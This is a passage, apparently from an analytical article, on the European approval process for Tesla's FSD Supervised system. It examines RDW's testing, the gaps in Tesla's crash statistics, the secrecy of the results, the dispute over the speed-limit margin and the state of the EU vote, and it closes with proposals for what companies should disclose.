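| Start manoeuvres itself on highways, without asking for hands on the wheel | 99% fewer minor collisions in highway lane changes in North America | Whether people made the harder lane changes |
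| Do the same on other roads | 95% fewer minor collisions in 214 million lane changes | Whether that holds for the European software |
| Start manoeuvres even if the driver is inattentive | Only 2.5% of lane changes followed an attention warning | How safe those lane changes were |
| Corner harder than the rules allow | 55–75% fewer hard-cornering events than people have | Whether the hard corners were safe |
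| Exceed the detected speed limit to suit the traffic | No faster than the median car in 98% of high-speed samples | Whether keeping up with speeding traffic is as safe as obeying the limit |

The third request has the weakest support. Tesla counted 513 million lane changes, of which about 13 million (2.5%) followed a warning. A regulator needs the collision rate for those 13 million to decide whether to let the car change lanes while the driver isn't paying attention. The findings Tesla lists for this exemption show only that drivers seldom need warnings and that lane changes as a whole are safe.

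Tesla also compared FSD in North America with hand-driven cars in Europe. RDW's warning that the North American and European versions of FSD differ undermines that comparison. Tesla had plenty of crash data on the North American version but very little on the European one, which was the version that needed approval.

### What RDW tested

RDW provisionally approved the system on April 10, 2026, after more than 18 months of work. The approved release was 2026.3.6, according to The Next Web (2026). A day earlier, Musk had announced that version 15 would use a model with ten times as many parameters, so the system RDW had examined was already due for replacement.

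In its June explanation, RDW described more than 1,000 test runs of its own and more than 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, including in busy city traffic and extreme weather. It also checked how Tesla collected its data, and RDW's data experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis. The agency used data from 1.8 million km driven on FSD in Europe and compared the test cars with the newest Teslas without FSD. This comparison avoids the two worst problems in Tesla's publicity, because the cars are of similar age and the roads are European.

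However, 1.8 million km is too little to compare crash rates. Hand-driven Teslas in Europe had 0.48 collisions per million km in Tesla's August count, so they would average only 0.9 collisions over that distance. Even if the test cars had no collisions, the upper limit on their rate, by the rule of three, would be about three and a half times the hand-driven rate. RDW must therefore have based its finding of equivalence mostly on the car's behavior in tests and on indirect measures of safety.

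RDW also gave a lot of weight to supervision, attributing the system's safety to continuous, strict monitoring of the driver. In April it described FSD as "safer than other driver assistance systems", but by June it said only "at least as safe as" them. The June wording matches what Article 39 requires, and RDW published no figures to support the stronger April claim.

RDW has also increased the frequency of Tesla's reporting from yearly to monthly. The customer data gathered since approval are better evidence on crashes than anything available before it. FSD had 12 collisions in 102 million km, a rate about 3.4 times lower than that of manual driving after adjusting for highways. Article 39 calls for a comparison with assistance systems that comply with Regulation 171, not with manual driving. But IIHS found little sign that such systems prevent crashes, so manual driving may be a fair substitute.

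### Secrecy and the statistics Tesla supplied

RDW has published the amount of testing but not the results or the pass marks. *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret* (Kirkham and Mannes, 2026) reported in August that the agency would not disclose how it evaluated FSD or why it judged the system safe, on the grounds that doing so would reveal Tesla's commercial secrets. Emails showed that Tesla had pressed for this secrecy since late 2024. Experts in European vehicle law told the reporters that RDW was withholding far too much.

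Tesla gave regulators misleading numbers. Reuters' *Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* described a November 2024 letter in which Tesla sent RDW a link to its American safety report. Soon after the Dutch approval, a Tesla policy manager emailed Swedish officials a presentation with the sevenfold claim and a claim that FSD could save 32,000 lives. The sevenfold figure compares airbag crashes with tow-aways, and neither claim addresses the legal test of equivalence.

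It is less clear that these numbers influenced anyone's decision. RDW told Reuters that it does not rely on marketing claims, and a Swedish investigator said that his agency looks "beyond headline figures". More worryingly, a Greek regulator who wanted to approve FSD cited data "from the other side of the Atlantic" showing a large drop in accidents, and the transport ministry would not tell Reuters whether the data were Tesla's.

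*Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026), a second Reuters investigation, republished by Claims Journal, examined the studies Tesla made for Europe. Seven traffic-safety researchers found that the FSD mileage was too small to compare crash rates. Tesla had relied on substitutes such as hard braking and honking, and it had compared its own trained drivers using FSD with ordinary owners driving by hand. All seven said the studies gave no evidence that FSD prevents fatal crashes.

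That is a fair verdict on Tesla's lobbying, in which the company promised to save lives. It does not by itself show that the approval was wrong, because the law requires equivalence, not proof that a system saves lives. The emails reported in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) raise a different concern. Tesla repeatedly tried to make the Dutch review less intensive and had some success in setting the methods. It also balked at a €365,000 bill. Five regulation experts who read the emails questioned RDW's impartiality. RDW replied that contact with a manufacturer is a routine part of any assessment.

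Outsiders can't settle such doubts by checking the results, because RDW keeps them confidential. The public has to trust the agency, and other countries have relied heavily on its work.

### Sweden, Finland and the speed limit

The most influential objection was that drivers could set the approved version of FSD to exceed the detected speed limit by up to 50%. The Swedish Transport Administration proposed in a letter of April 30 to vote against Europe-wide approval unless Tesla disabled this function, according to trend.at's *Schweden zweifelt an Teslas Fahrerassistenzsystem FSD* (2026).

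On a road with an 80 km/h limit, the 50% setting allowed 120 km/h, a speed at which a car has 2.25 times as much kinetic energy. The Danish road authority, which had given provisional approval in June, answered that the driver is always fully responsible for obeying the limit, according to B.T.'s *Færdselsstyrelsen efter svensk Tesla-skepsis* (2026). That makes the driver liable for any fine but leaves open whether the function leads to faster driving, which is what matters for equivalence.

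Traficom publicly explained its doubts about FSD in more detail than any other regulator. Its overall view was positive, and it accepted that the software often makes safer decisions than a person. Traficom said Tesla wanted the speed margin because the system sometimes misreads the limit and would otherwise drive too slowly for the traffic. But the margin also makes it easy to speed deliberately, and Traficom expected many Finns to do so.

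The Finnish agency also worried about sudden errors. A driver whose hands are off the wheel must grab it, perhaps while it is turning, before steering away from danger. Traficom wanted to be sure that this extra step did not leave drivers with less control than they have with existing systems. It was also examining how FSD overtakes on two-way roads where bends and hills block the cameras' view. Regulators can't assess either risk from average crash rates on American highways.

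ETSC objects to the procedure as well. In April, ETSC's *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) said that FSD seemed to go beyond what even the next planned revision of Regulation 171 would allow. If the EU authorises an exemption, the European Commission must then start changing the general rules to match, according to ETSC's *Letter Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*. Traficom expects that to take about two years, after which every manufacturer could use the technology. A judgement that depends on how strictly Tesla monitors its drivers would thus shape the rules for companies that monitor theirs differently, and the committee that makes it meets in private.

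### Where the European vote stands

Tesla made several concessions in the autumn. Nedelea's *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany* reports that Germany's transport ministry announced on October 6 that it would support approval with a 10% speed margin and a new name. RDW said on November 3 that it had approved the lower margin, according to Afonso's *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (2026). Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* reports that the margin now resets to zero each time the car starts, drivers must hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h, and attention warnings come earlier.

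On the 80 km/h road, FSD may now go no faster than 88 km/h, where the car has 1.21 times the kinetic energy it has at the limit, instead of 2.25 times. Regulators achieved this large improvement by examining one behaviour, without any crash statistics. But the cap works only if the car reads the speed limit correctly, and Claims Journal reported in September that a Belgian safety group had found it often does not.

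France's transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, refused Tesla's assisted-driving system in July but announced on December 4 that France would vote for it, according to *La France votera pour la conduite assistée de Tesla dans l'UE* (Loupia, 2026). The EU's technical committee for motor vehicles could vote on December 15. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

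By Jakobi's count, twelve states have recognised the Dutch approval, most recently Italy. If they all vote in favour, along with the Netherlands, Germany and France, Tesla will have exactly the 15 states it needs. However, a country that has allowed FSD at home does not have to support it for the whole EU. Germany, France and Italy together have nearly half of the EU's population.

Jakobi reports that the Commission is preparing a draft decision, but that everyone involved still thinks more technical changes are needed before Europe-wide approval. If the committee rejects the draft, the national approvals will lapse after six months.

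### What companies would need to disclose

Tesla already has data that could narrow most of these disputes. It would need to publish miles and crashes by road type, with FSD on and off, for the same country, model and software version. Country and version matter because Tesla's largest data set covers cars that the Dutch regulator, RDW, considers a different product. Monthly figures would also let outsiders see whether a change such as the new speed margin affected crashes.

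The crashes being compared have to match in severity. If Tesla counts airbag deployments on FSD, it should compare them with airbag deployments in human driving, and it should likewise compare injuries with injuries and deaths with deaths. It should also break down injuries by type of road user, because the total can fall while the number of injured pedestrians rises.

Researchers independent of both the company and the regulator also need the methods and enough of the records to repeat the calculation. Dudley Curtis of ETSC suggested to Reuters that Tesla give its data to a university for verification. Commercial secrecy is a legitimate reason to protect source code or neural network designs, but a poor reason to withhold mileage, crash counts and the definition of a crash. Tesla published all three for North America, by road type, when it wanted European approval, and IIHS used Waymo's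 mileage to check that company's record.

This would allow a fair test of the average and a better test of equivalence, but a car can run many red lights without hitting anyone. To judge whether a system drives as a careful person would, regulators also need data on the violations and near misses that the senators asked NHTSA to collect.
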